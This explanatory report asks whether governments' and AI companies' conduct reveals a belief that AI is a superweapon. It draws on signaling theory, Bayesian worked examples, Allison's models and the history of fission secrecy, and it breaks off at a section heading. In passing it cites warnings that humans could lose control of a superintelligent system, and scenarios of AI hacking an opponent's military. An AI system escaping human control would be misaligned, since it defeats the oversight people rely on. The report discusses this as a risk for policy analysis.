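# State and lab behavior as evidence of whether decision-makers believe AI is a superweapon

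## What it would mean to believe that AI is a superweapon

Strategists disagree about how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will affect the balance of power between states. Some expect a superweapon, a technology that would let its first owner defeat or coerce any rival. Others expect a general-purpose technology like electricity, which is useful across the whole economy and changes a country only as people adopt it. Governments and AI companies have to decide now how much to spend, what to keep secret and whom to sell to, and those decisions give some evidence of what they expect.

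Their language often fits the superweapon. In June 2026 John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, said it would not be misplaced to call the capabilities of cutting-edge AI "akin to digital nuclear weapons", according to AFP's *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons* (2026). Energy Secretary Chris Wright had already described the AI race as "Manhattan Project 2", after the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, finds such comparisons everywhere in government rhetoric. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins, as Sinha (2026) recounts in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*

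The companies that build AI sell it by subscription around the world. Microsoft estimated in November 2025 that 26.3 percent of working-age Americans and 15.4 percent of working-age Chinese used AI, according to *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Nobody ever released the atomic bomb to the public, and two experts whom Gibbons quotes think the comparison between AI and the bomb fails for that reason. The US government does sometimes intervene, but in one 2026 case it did so after the models already had customers. It ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two most capable models, and within hours the company had disabled them for every customer, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*.

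### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most cognitive work. Definitions vary, but most of those used in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) describe a system that does a broad range of valuable tasks at least as well as a person, with some autonomy. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive work.

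At the United Nations, Trump proposed "super intelligence" as a new name for AI as a whole, so an American official who has used the phrase since then may mean nothing more advanced than today's chatbots. When Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that superintelligence "is arriving", Wilkins (2026), in *Urgent Calls To Halt AI Race Grow*, had to explain that Wang meant machines far beyond the best human minds, not AI in general.

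A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Its weights are the numbers set during training. A thief who copies them can run the model without having paid to train it, so if AI is a superweapon, a spy could steal it by copying a file.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that no rival or coalition could resist its holder. A superweapon is one way to gain that lead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses "superweapon" more loosely, for two tiers of advantage. A state with what the paper calls subnuclear dominance could subdue adversaries in most disputes but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could disregard even those. Only the monopoly is a decisive strategic advantage, because a rival that can still destroy the holder's cities can still resist.

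### From capable AI to military dominance

*Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024 by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, is the best-known statement of the superweapon view. It argues that once AI systems can do the work of scientists and engineers, their owner can run billions of them, each smarter than the best human researcher, and use them to complete a century of weapons development in less than a decade. Robotics then automates physical labor, so the same country can also manufacture on a much larger scale. Aschenbrenner thinks growth of tens of percent a year is plausible, and that the country could then build millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.

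Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give a military advantage as large as the one the American-led coalition had over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition was some 20 to 30 years ahead in sensors, guided munitions and stealth, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks.

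Iraq had no nuclear weapons, however, so the argument must also explain how AI could overcome a nuclear deterrent. Aschenbrenner suggests that better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage nuclear forces on the ground, and robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. If AI systems improve themselves very quickly, he thinks a lead of months might be enough, because the first superintelligent systems could shut down an opponent's military by hacking, even before they were widely deployed. He admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow all this down, but argues that a decisive advantage does not require godlike inventions.

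Hendrycks (who directs the Center for AI Safety), the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Wang reach the same conclusion by a shorter argument. They argue that superintelligence would speed up all later military invention, and that the only state to have it might be as overwhelming as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs. Their candidate superweapons include a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, a "transparent ocean" in which submarines cannot hide, and a missile defense good enough to remove an enemy's ability to retaliate.

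Hendrycks and colleagues disagree with Aschenbrenner about how governments should respond. He wants the United States and its allies to win the race with a healthy lead. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage any state that makes an open bid for dominance, by cyberattack or if necessary by bombing its data centers, and they want governments to keep that threat credible to deter such bids. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Since people who agree on what AI could do recommend such different conduct, a government's decision not to race doesn't show that it disbelieves AI is a superweapon.

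Political scientists have challenged the military part of the argument. James Fearon, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that even AGI could deliver a reliable disarming strike on a well-prepared nuclear power. The attacker could never rehearse the operation under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its systems from outside networks or find other ways of delivering a bomb. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, adds that war is a contest between opponents who adapt. In Ukraine, each advance in drones has led to countermeasures such as jamming and netting. An AGI could plan an attack on prepared defenses to minimize losses, but the losses would still be heavy. Winning battles might not achieve political goals either, since the United States failed to remake Afghanistan and Iraq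 despite having ample firepower.

How well these objections apply depends on how much time the defender has. The two sides in Ukraine have broadly comparable technology and months in which to copy each other, while the armies in the Gulf War were decades apart in technology. Ukraine is therefore a poor guide for anyone who expects AI to open a gap of decades within a year or two. Weisiger concedes that cyberattack is the most plausible case for a large AGI advantage, but argues that it would not leave an enemy defenseless, because an attacker, however skilled, cannot reliably get into a computer with no outside connection.

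### The case for a general-purpose technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to a much earlier step in the argument. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes the invention of new AI methods, the development of products that use them, and adoption, when people and organizations change how they work. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can move. A laboratory can therefore make a dramatic advance while hospitals, factories and ministries carry on much as before, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic and social effects to take decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term allows for very large effects. But they reject the usual conception of superintelligence as incoherent.

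*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) argues that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, and that many of the limits on its power lie outside the system. A model cannot get a drug through clinical trials by rewriting its own code. By the same reasoning, it cannot get a new missile through testing, production and crew training that way. If this is right, Aschenbrenner's billion automated scientists would produce many designs and then have to wait for them to be tested and built. He would answer that robots can do the building too, and that hacking needs no factory. Much of the disagreement about superweapons is over whether an advance in the laboratory could lead to victory without these slow steps.

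Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, reaches a related view from the history of great powers. According to a summary that EIG, an economic policy group, wrote for its podcast, Ding argues that being first to a new technology matters less than most people think. It matters more that the technology can make every sector more productive and that the country can spread it through those sectors. Ding told the host, in *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), that it was an illusion to see China as about to overtake the United States in AI, because China was still a fast follower. According to ChinaTalk, Ding also finds that China is worse at spreading technology than people usually assume. He still held his view in early 2026, when he told the South China Morning Post, in *China vs. USA* (2026), that a "diffusion marathon" lasting decades would decide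 the contest.

Someone who agrees with Ding that AI competition is a marathon may still think that AI will settle which country leads the world, and may subsidize and guard it for that reason. But they would not expect a moment after which the country that is behind can no longer catch up.

Events since 2025 have cast some doubt on the prediction that AI will take decades to spread. Microsoft, cited by CSIS, claims that AI has spread faster than any other general-purpose technology in history. Narayanan and Kapoor have also shifted their emphasis. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. They still hold that human and organizational change will set the pace of AI's impact, and they expect very capable models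 to remain widely available. That last expectation is furthest from the superweapon view, because a technology that reaches everyone quickly may be very disruptive but gives no single owner a monopoly.

### Wonder weapons as an open question

Some analysts do not choose between these views. Jim Mitre of RAND, a research organization that has long advised the US government, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that AGI poses five hard problems for national security, and he listed "wonder weapons" first. His testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), gives the example of a first cyberattack so thorough that the victim cannot retaliate in kind. Mitre said that AGI "might" enable such an attack and that the government should plan for it. His second problem is closer to Ding's view, because the history of military innovation suggests that adopting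 a technology well matters more than achieving the breakthrough. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* similarly argues that nobody can know the path AI will take, so policymakers should account for that uncertainty when they compare strategies.

Mitre also warned that what nations believe about a first-mover advantage could matter as much as the technology. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that a government might strike first if it fears its rival is about to carry out a disarming strike with AGI, even though such a strike may be unrealistic. Weisiger argues, more hopefully, that leaders will have little reason for secrecy or haste if they come to think the military advantage is modest.

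### Four beliefs that people confuse

An official who compares AI to the atomic bomb may be expressing any of several beliefs, only one of which is that AI is a superweapon.

To believe that AI is a superweapon is to believe that whoever gets the most advanced AI first, and keeps it from others, can dominate them. Someone who believes this would give up almost anything for exclusive possession, because a rival with a copy would cancel the advantage.

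The claim that AI is useful to armies, as trucks and radios are, is much weaker than the claim that it is a superweapon. A defense ministry that buys AI to steer drones or sort intelligence expects some help from it, and may expect its enemies to buy the same. Weisiger thinks AI may strengthen well-supplied defensive positions most of all, which would make conquest harder.

Others believe that AI is dangerous to everyone, including its owner. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that people could lose control of a superintelligent system altogether. If that happened, the first owner would suffer an accident rather than gain a weapon. Fearon worries that AGI will help small groups make biological or chemical weapons, a danger that grows with the number of owners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seems to have had a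 danger to everyone in mind when he called for an international regulator modeled on the nuclear one, a proposal that AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* criticizes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a different nuclear comparison, about selling Nvidia's AI chips to China, which the technology writer M.G. Siegler includes in a list of such analogies. Worrying about what one particular rival would acquire is closer to believing that AI is a superweapon.

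Finally, many people believe that AI is very profitable. Hendrycks and colleagues write that some of the world's most powerful corporations are already funding several "AI Manhattan Projects". Calling them that assumes the companies are trying to build a superweapon, but a company that expected to sell AI to every office would also spend enormous sums. It would also want as many customers as possible, which would be strange if it believed its product was a superweapon.

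One person can hold all of these beliefs, and Aschenbrenner more or less does, but they imply different actions. On its own, Ratcliffe's phrase "digital nuclear weapons" could mean either an arsenal for the United States to own or a hazard to keep away from hackers.

### Whose beliefs

Four groups make most of the decisions that bear on the question. The president and the executive departments set export rules, run the Energy Department's laboratories and can restrict information. Congress approves funding and writes the laws. A commission that advises it recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project in 2024 to acquire AGI, as Rendall and colleagues note. The US intelligence agencies see more of what rivals are doing than anyone else in Washington, but disclose the least about it. Executives at the leading AI companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, decide what to release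 and how well to guard their technology.

The last group is the Chinese party-state, meaning the Communist Party and the government it directs. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first, although Americans who favor a race tend to assume that Beijing is competing. The analyst Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at AGI at all and want to put AI to use as a powerful general-purpose technology. Brookings published his testimony as *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026).

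## How conduct can reveal belief, and when it cannot

Outsiders cannot directly observe how likely any of these groups thinks it is that AI will be a superweapon, but they can see some of what the groups do and try to infer a revealed belief from it. A revealed belief is an expectation inferred from what someone does rather than what they say. Economists and political scientists have studied this kind of inference for decades, and many of their findings are about how it goes wrong.

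Economists first used conduct to infer what people want, an approach called revealed preference. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, recounts how Paul Samuelson imagined watching one shopper buy goods at many different prices and incomes. If the shopper is consistent, those purchases limit what he or she could choose at new prices, so an observer can make predictions without asking the shopper. This works cleanly when people know what each choice will bring them. Someone choosing a college or an investment does not know, so the choice depends on what they expect as well as what they want.

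Manski uses the ultimatum game to illustrate the problem. One player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, which experimenters had taken as evidence that people like fairness. Manski considers six types of proposer, who combine two motives (wanting only their own money, or caring equally about both players' money) with three expectations about which offers the other player will accept. Four of the six types offer exactly half, so a selfish proposer who expects the other player to refuse a low offer behaves just like a fair-minded one.

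Any attempt to infer beliefs from a security budget faces an identification problem. More than one explanation fits the data equally well, and more data of the same kind cannot show which one is correct. Suppose three officials can each buy protection for an AI model.

- One sees a 5 percent chance of a loss of 1,000, perhaps because the model might turn out to be a superweapon. The expected loss is 50.
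- Another sees a 50 percent chance of a loss of 100, from ordinary theft of trade secrets. The expected loss is again 50.
- A third sees a 50 percent chance of a loss of 1,000, but thinks the protection would stop only one thief in ten. It is therefore worth 50 to this official too.

All three would pay up to 50, although the third official is ten times as worried about the large loss as the first. This calculation assumes that the officials care only about average losses. Someone who especially feared ruin would pay more than 50 to avoid the rare disaster, and someone whose legislature had approved only 50 would spend 50 whatever they feared. Because a choice depends on belief, stakes and constraints, we can't infer the belief from the choice alone.

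Economists usually assume that people's expectations are correct, so that they have only preferences left to infer from choices. Manski finds this assumption implausible, because ordinary people face the same difficulties in forecasting the future as economists do. It can also lead researchers to the wrong conclusion. If young people ignore their own ability when they estimate what schooling will earn them, a researcher who assumes that they consider it may wrongly conclude that they do not care about earnings. An analyst convinced that AI is a superweapon could make the same mistake about a government, reading its inaction as indifference to danger when its officials have different expectations about AI.

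Manski would rather ask people for their probabilities. That works in a survey about job loss or retirement income, where respondents have little reason to lie, but it is less reliable with ministers and chief executives, who have many reasons to lie.

### What a listener can learn from cheap talk

Cheap talk is a statement that carries no penalty for its speaker if it is false. It can still be informative. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something and a receiver who must act on the sender's message. In the model, the sender in effect reports only a range in which the truth lies, and messages can be more informative when the two sides want more similar things.

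An invented example shows why the ranges appear. An intelligence agency knows the probability that AI is a superweapon, while the legislature considers every value from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. The legislature wants to set the agency's AI budget, as a percentage of the maximum, equal to that probability. The agency always wants ten points more. If the legislature took exact figures at face value, the agency would add ten to each, and the legislature would soon stop believing them. But the agency can credibly say "low" or "high". The legislature takes "low" to mean 0 to 30 and "high" to mean 30 to 100, and sets the budget at the midpoint, 15 or 65. When the true figure is 30, the agency wants 40, which is equally far from both budgets. It therefore prefers to say "low" when the figure is below 30 and "high" when it is above 30, so it has no reason to lie.

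In this example, "low" narrows the truth to a range of 30 points, while "high" narrows it only to a range of 70. Alarm from someone who gains by raising alarm is therefore less informative than reassurance from the same person. When the CIA's director compares AI to nuclear weapons, or a chief executive tells investors that superintelligence is near, listeners should allow for what the speaker stands to gain. When one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, talk conveys nothing, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare. Rival governments are rarely that opposed, since both want to avoid a nuclear war.

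### Why cost alone is not enough

In the model in *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), a costly action can reveal a hidden trait only if it costs less for people who have that trait. Some workers produce 1 for an employer and others produce 2, and the employer cannot tell them apart. Education does not make anyone more productive, but an amount *y* costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive workers only *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches some threshold and 1 to everyone else.

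Reaching the threshold raises a worker's pay by 1. If the threshold is 1.5, reaching it would cost a less productive worker 1.5 and a more productive worker 0.75, so only the more productive enroll. Any threshold between 1 and 2 separates the two groups in this way. If education cost everyone the same, both groups would make the same choice, and the employer would learn nothing from a diploma, however expensive it was.

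A costly signal is an act that would be too expensive for someone who lacked the belief or intention it conveys. Spending on data centers largely fails this test as a signal that a company believes AI is a superweapon, since a company that expects only to sell AI widely would pay for them too. Spence notes that a characteristic can be a signal for one type of job and not for another. Similarly, data centers are good evidence that a company expects AI to be valuable, but much weaker evidence of what kind of value it expects.

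*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make a signal to other states costly. They can sink costs, for example by mobilizing troops, which costs money whatever happens next. Or they can tie their hands, typically by making a public threat or promise that their own citizens will punish them for breaking. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, although this makes war more likely. Fearon acknowledged that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to hold in every real case.

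Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) points out that Fearon's two mechanisms differ in when the sender bears the cost and in whether the size of that cost depends on what happens later. Combining these two differences gives four mechanisms. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, proposes examples of each for AI.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Can later events change the cost? | AI example from CSET |
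|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Building large facilities for testing AI |
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only for backing down | A public commitment to test models |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Continuing to account for how data centers use AI chips |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, the sender can recover some of the cost | Investing in models that people can interpret more easily |

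Real acts usually combine these types of cost. Quek's example is a nuclear base in an allied country, where construction is a sunk cost and upkeep is an installment cost. In Quek's experiments, sunk, tied-hands and installment costs made a signal more credible only when they were high, while reducible costs helped even when they were low. For AI, this suggests giving little weight to low-cost gestures, such as a voluntary pledge that nobody enforces.

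CSET assumes a sender with an intention it may want to reveal and a receiver trying to read it. It warns that signaling often doesn't work this way in practice. Some signals are unintentional, some cost more than the sender expected, and companies may not count costs as governments do. CSET studies intentions, and knowing a sender's intention may not show whether it believes AI is a superweapon. A company that commits to testing its models may show that it intends to be careful, but it could have that intention because it fears an accident, wants to please regulators or thinks its model could defeat an army.

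### Signaling when both sides expect a decisive advantage

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies the theory to the superweapon by asking how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival. If it cannot convince them, a frightened rival might start a war to stop it from getting the advantage.

Their formal model has two countries, the United States and a rival. The United States is either restrained or aggressive and knows which, while the rival knows only the odds. The United States sends a signal, and the rival then decides whether to fight a preventive war, in which each side loses *c*. If the rival holds back, the United States is certain to acquire the advantage and decides whether to exploit it. Exploiting it is worth *V*<sub>D</sub> to an aggressive United States and nothing to a restrained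 one. The rival then loses *V*<sub>B</sub>, which is greater than *c*.

Sunk costs cannot distinguish the two types in this model. Both types want to avoid the war, but the aggressive type has more to gain from avoiding it because it expects to dominate its rival afterwards. It will therefore accept any sunk cost that the restrained type would accept. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

Tying hands can work better. If the United States arranges to suffer a penalty of at least *V*<sub>D</sub> for exploiting its advantage, even an aggressive government will hold back, and the rival has no need to fight. But the rival still doesn't learn which type of government it faces, because both types accept the penalty and hold back. The signal separates them only if an aggressive government would rather fight at once than leave its advantage unused, and if the penalty exceeds *V*<sub>D</sub>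 by at least the cost of the war.

Governments can also change their minds or get new leaders. Suppose there is a probability *p* that a restrained government turns aggressive before it gains the advantage. Its rival then refrains from attacking only if *p* is at most *c*/*V*<sub>B</sub>. If domination would be ten times as bad for the rival as war, it attacks if *p* is above 10 percent.

The model assumes that both sides know the advantage is coming, so no signal within it can reveal whether the United States believes in a superweapon. Patell and Guest accept that a real rival may doubt whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course to get it, and whether it would want to use it. An outside observer has similar doubts about American beliefs. Gentle treatment of China would not settle those doubts, and neither would a decision not to race. Officials who believe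 in a superweapon may want to avoid provoking a war before they have it.

Patell and Guest also observe that if AI makes an economy grow enormously, sums that look huge today may later seem trivial. Someone who expects such growth gives up less than it appears when they promise to pay a large sum in ten years. Long-term financial commitments are therefore a weaker test of belief than sacrifices made now.

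### Signals and indices

All these models concern messages that somebody chose to send, but much of the best evidence about belief comes from what people do without an audience in mind. The political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals, which an actor sends to influence observers, from indices, which observers trust because they are hard to fake. Jack Snyder's 2000 profile *Robert Jervis* describes indices as too costly, or too integral to what the actor is, to counterfeit. Spence borrowed both words but used "index" only for traits that people cannot alter, such as age.

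A company's blog post about security is a signal in Jervis's sense, while the number of employees who can copy its model weights is closer to an index. Restricting that access slows down research, and few companies would accept the delay just to impress outsiders who may never learn about the restriction. So secret conduct can be better evidence than public conduct, though outsiders usually see it late and only in part, through leaks, lawsuits and audits.

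Jervis also studied how actors manipulate indices. Once a government knows that foreign analysts count its data centers or read its budget documents, it can shape what they find. Observers also make mistakes when no one is manipulating them, because they tend to see what they expect to see. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, a superhuman Go-playing program built by DeepMind, which Google's parent company owns. The Chinese researchers repeatedly treated this private company's achievement as an extension of American state power.

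### A worked example

Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine evidence that points in different directions. It uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an act if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. An act with a ratio of 1 is not evidence either way. The numbers that follow are illustrative.

Imagine 1,000 governments, of which 200 believe that AI is a superweapon. An analyst who knows nothing else about one of these governments should put the chance that it believes this at 20 percent. The analyst then learns that the government keeps its AI research secret. Suppose 90 percent of believers would do this, but so would 70 percent of the others, because they have trade secrets to protect and embarrassments to hide. Next, the analyst learns that the government has let its companies sell advanced AI chips to its main rival, which 10 percent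 of believers and 60 percent of the others would allow.

| What the analyst knows | Believers who fit | Others who fit | Chance that the government is a believer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| It keeps its research secret | 180 | 560 | about 24% |
| It also sells chips to its rival | 18 | 336 | about 5% |

The secrecy is only weak evidence of belief, because its likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. The chip sale is much stronger evidence against it, because its ratio is 0.1/0.6, or one sixth.

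The answer is only as accurate as the probabilities the analyst assumes. Some believers might sell chips to keep the rival dependent on a supply they could cut off. If 30 percent of believers would sell, the probability of belief after a sale is about 14 percent. If the analyst keeps the original probabilities of selling but starts with a 50 percent probability of belief, the result is about 18 percent. Careful analysts can reasonably disagree about the same conduct, though in all these versions the sale makes belief less likely.

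A more serious mistake is to count one decision several times. Suppose an AI company stops publishing its methods, tightens its confidentiality agreements, bars visitors, restricts what staff may say at conferences and divides its research teams from one another. An analyst who treats these as five independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, will raise the probability that the company believes AI is a superweapon from 20 percent to about 47 percent. But if the company's lawyers wrote one policy that required all five, a company that took the first step had to take the others whatever it believed, and the right answer is still 24 percent. Each further act counts only to the extent that, given the earlier acts, a believer is more likely to take it than a non-believer.

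The same caution applies to the table, which assumes that governments with the same belief are equally likely to sell chips whether or not they keep secrets. If commercial ambition drives both secrecy and sales, non-believers who keep secrets will be especially likely to sell, and the sale will be slightly stronger evidence against belief than the table suggests.

### Whose belief is it?

The example also treats a government as a single decision-maker. Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, argued that a conglomerate of large organizations and political actors makes government policy. He explained the American blockade of Cuba in 1962, which followed the Soviet Union's placement of missiles there, in three ways.

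His rational policy model treats the government as one person and explains the choice of a blockade by how it served that person's goals. The organizational process model explains the choice by what large organizations are able and accustomed to do, since leaders mostly choose from the options those organizations offer. The bureaucratic politics model explains it as the result of bargaining among officials with different jobs and interests, and none of them may have chosen that result alone.

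Suppose a government classifies an AI project in the same month that it approves a sale of chips to its rival. This looks incoherent, or like a very subtle plan, under the rational policy model, but it is unremarkable under the other two. The security office may have classified the project because its rules cover everything of that type, while the president may have approved the sale, over the defense ministry's objections, to win a trade concession. If the ministry's officials believe that AI is a superweapon and the president does not, the government has no single belief for its conduct to reveal. Companies have the same divisions on a smaller scale, between researchers, salespeople and lawyers.

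In *Rethinking Allison's Models*, Bendor and Hammond (1992) examined the internal logic of all three models and concluded that they need substantial reformulation. Analysts can also misuse the models, because it is easy to invent a bureaucratic quarrel after the event to explain anything. The safest way to use them is to ask who made a decision and what else that person or office could have done.

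Leaders' beliefs still matter when routine and departmental bargaining shape policy. Presidents can overrule departments, and one who expected a rival to gain a superweapon within a few years would have an overwhelming reason to do so. If routine and bargaining keep deciding important questions about AI for years, the people at the top probably do not hold that belief very strongly.

### Five tests

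Scholars cannot observe other people's reasons, and Joseph O'Mahoney, a political scientist at Seton Hall University, describes three ways to deal with this. They can assume a reason and see what it explains, avoid attributing reasons to individuals, or use evidence to decide between possible reasons. He warns that too much skepticism about such evidence leaves us understanding less. Five questions are useful for anyone who takes the third approach with AI.

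1. What did the act cost the actor, and would it have been a worse bargain for someone who did not believe in a superweapon? The cost can be lost sales, delay or the departure of good staff as well as money, and it should be judged against what the actor can afford.

2. How well do rival motives explain the act? Profit, fear of lawsuits, electoral advantage and bureaucratic habit account for a great deal of what companies and governments do. Where one of them would have produced the same act anyway, the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

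3. Who was the intended audience? A speech to investors or a budget committee deserves a discount for what the speaker hoped to get from them. Conduct that the actor expected nobody outside to see deserves more weight.

4. How easily could the actor reverse it? A government can lift a temporary restriction next month if it proves mistaken, so imposing one takes little conviction. Nobody can recall model weights once strangers have downloaded them, and a believer should be very reluctant to take a step like that.

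5. What would a believer have done that this actor did not do? If 80 percent of believers would take some precaution and only 10 percent of others would, failing to take it lowers a 20 percent chance of belief to about 5 percent. The actor must have been able to take the precaution, however. A company cannot classify its own research, because only a government has that power, and a ministry cannot spend money that the legislature has refused it.

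## The historical comparison: fission secrecy and the Manhattan Project

The atomic bomb is the best-documented case of people acting on a belief that they could build a superweapon. Archives and memoirs now show roughly what scientists and leaders in several countries knew and when, so historians can compare this with what each of them did. Their actions matched their knowledge less closely than people usually assume when they compare AI to the Manhattan Project.

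At the end of 1938, chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus. If each split released neutrons that split more nuclei, the chain reaction might supply the energy for a power station or a bomb.

### Physicists censor themselves

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had acted on this idea before anyone knew which element would work. In the mid-1930s he patented a chain reaction, and he assigned one patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Fear of a weapon explains the secret patent better than profit, because an inventor can hardly sell an invention that nobody may read about. British scientists nonetheless suspected that he wanted to make money, according to Physics Today (1976).

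Around the start of February 1939, Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, who was studying fission at Columbia University, to withhold results from publication so that Nazi Germany would not see them. Fermi answered "Nuts!", as Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) recount in *Nuclear Fission*. He thought a chain reaction too unlikely to justify abandoning the openness of science. By March, experiments had shown that fission releases neutrons, and Szilard and Edward Teller changed Fermi's mind. The Columbia physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review* to establish the date of their discoveries, but asked the journal to delay publication. Several other American and British physicists agreed to cooperate.

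In Paris, Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team ignored Szilard's appeal and submitted its own results for publication, and the Americans then lifted their ban. The French also expected a great deal from fission, but according to Badash and colleagues, they cared far more about a power source than a bomb and wanted to secure their country's position in a new industry. That goal gave them a reason to publish first.

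On April 22, 1939, *Nature* printed a French paper reporting 3.5 neutrons per fission, and the consequences came quickly. Two days later, two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office about a possible explosive. By the end of the month, German officials had decided to acquire all the uranium in Germany, and a British minister had asked colleagues to obtain whatever uranium Belgium had.

American self-censorship took hold only in mid-1940, after war had broken out in Europe. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, organized a committee under the National Research Council to review papers on fission before journals printed them. The committee had no legal power and relied on authors and editors to cooperate. The system was still taking shape in June 1940, when Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson announced in the *Physical Review* that they had made element 93, later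 called neptunium. Neptunium decays into plutonium, which can also fuel a bomb and is easier to separate from uranium than uranium isotopes are from each other, so their paper gave foreign physicists a clue to a second route to the weapon. The journal did hold back the paper announcing plutonium until after the war.

Fermi also withheld his finding, made in the fall of 1940, that graphite absorbed few enough neutrons to be useful in a reactor. When Szilard pressed him to keep it secret, he lost his temper but eventually gave way. Early in 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite incorrectly and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. His colleagues had no American result to check against, and the German project turned to heavy water, which it never had in sufficient quantity. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that this mistake doomed the German bomb,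 and that AI companies should guard their own discoveries as carefully. A history quoted in *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes only that the German program might have gone differently.

The historian David Holloway gave other reasons for the German failure in a 2018 interview (*David Holloway's Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History). German physicists were divided. When the armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked Werner Heisenberg in 1942 how much money he needed, Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer decided the physicists were not serious. Secrecy about graphite probably helped the Allies, but Germany also never made the industrial commitment that a bomb required.

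### What Flerov inferred from the missing papers

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov helped discover in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously. In 1942, while serving in the air force, he searched scientific journals for foreign work on fission. Nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published anything on the subject for two years, according to the Linda Hall Library. Flerov concluded that foreign governments had made the research secret because they were working on a bomb.

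Flerov was inferring a belief from conduct, which could have had other explanations. The war had thinned the journals generally. A wartime item in TIME reported that so little new research was free of secrecy that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one. Fewer physics papers overall would have been only weak evidence of a bomb. But fission had been the most exciting subject in the field, and it disappeared from the journals of countries on both sides of the war. Americans also had not responded to Flerov's own discovery. Igor Golovin, who worked with the Soviet project's scientific director, later gave this as one reason the Soviets became convinced, in a passage that the bookseller Ptak quotes. Commercial secrecy could not easily explain the silence either, because nobody was yet selling anything based on fission.

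Flerov was right, but the same reasoning would have misled him a year and a half earlier. Papers on atomic subjects stopped appearing at the end of 1940, according to *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025). No government decided to build a bomb until Britain did in the late summer of 1941. In the months between, the missing papers reflected physicists' fears, which their governments did not yet share.

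A policy meant to keep fission research from Germany had helped to alert Flerov, a Soviet physicist, who wrote to several scientists and officials, and finally to Stalin. He warned that once the West had a bomb there would be "no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning Soviet research. Stalin may never have seen the letter, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. Sergei Kaftanov, who was in charge of science for the wartime government, also received one. He later recalled the letters as an essential factor in the decision to start a Soviet program, according to the biography *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*. Soviet spies had supplied more direct evidence by the time of that decision, so it is hard to know how much difference the letters made.

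### From $6,000 to $2 billion

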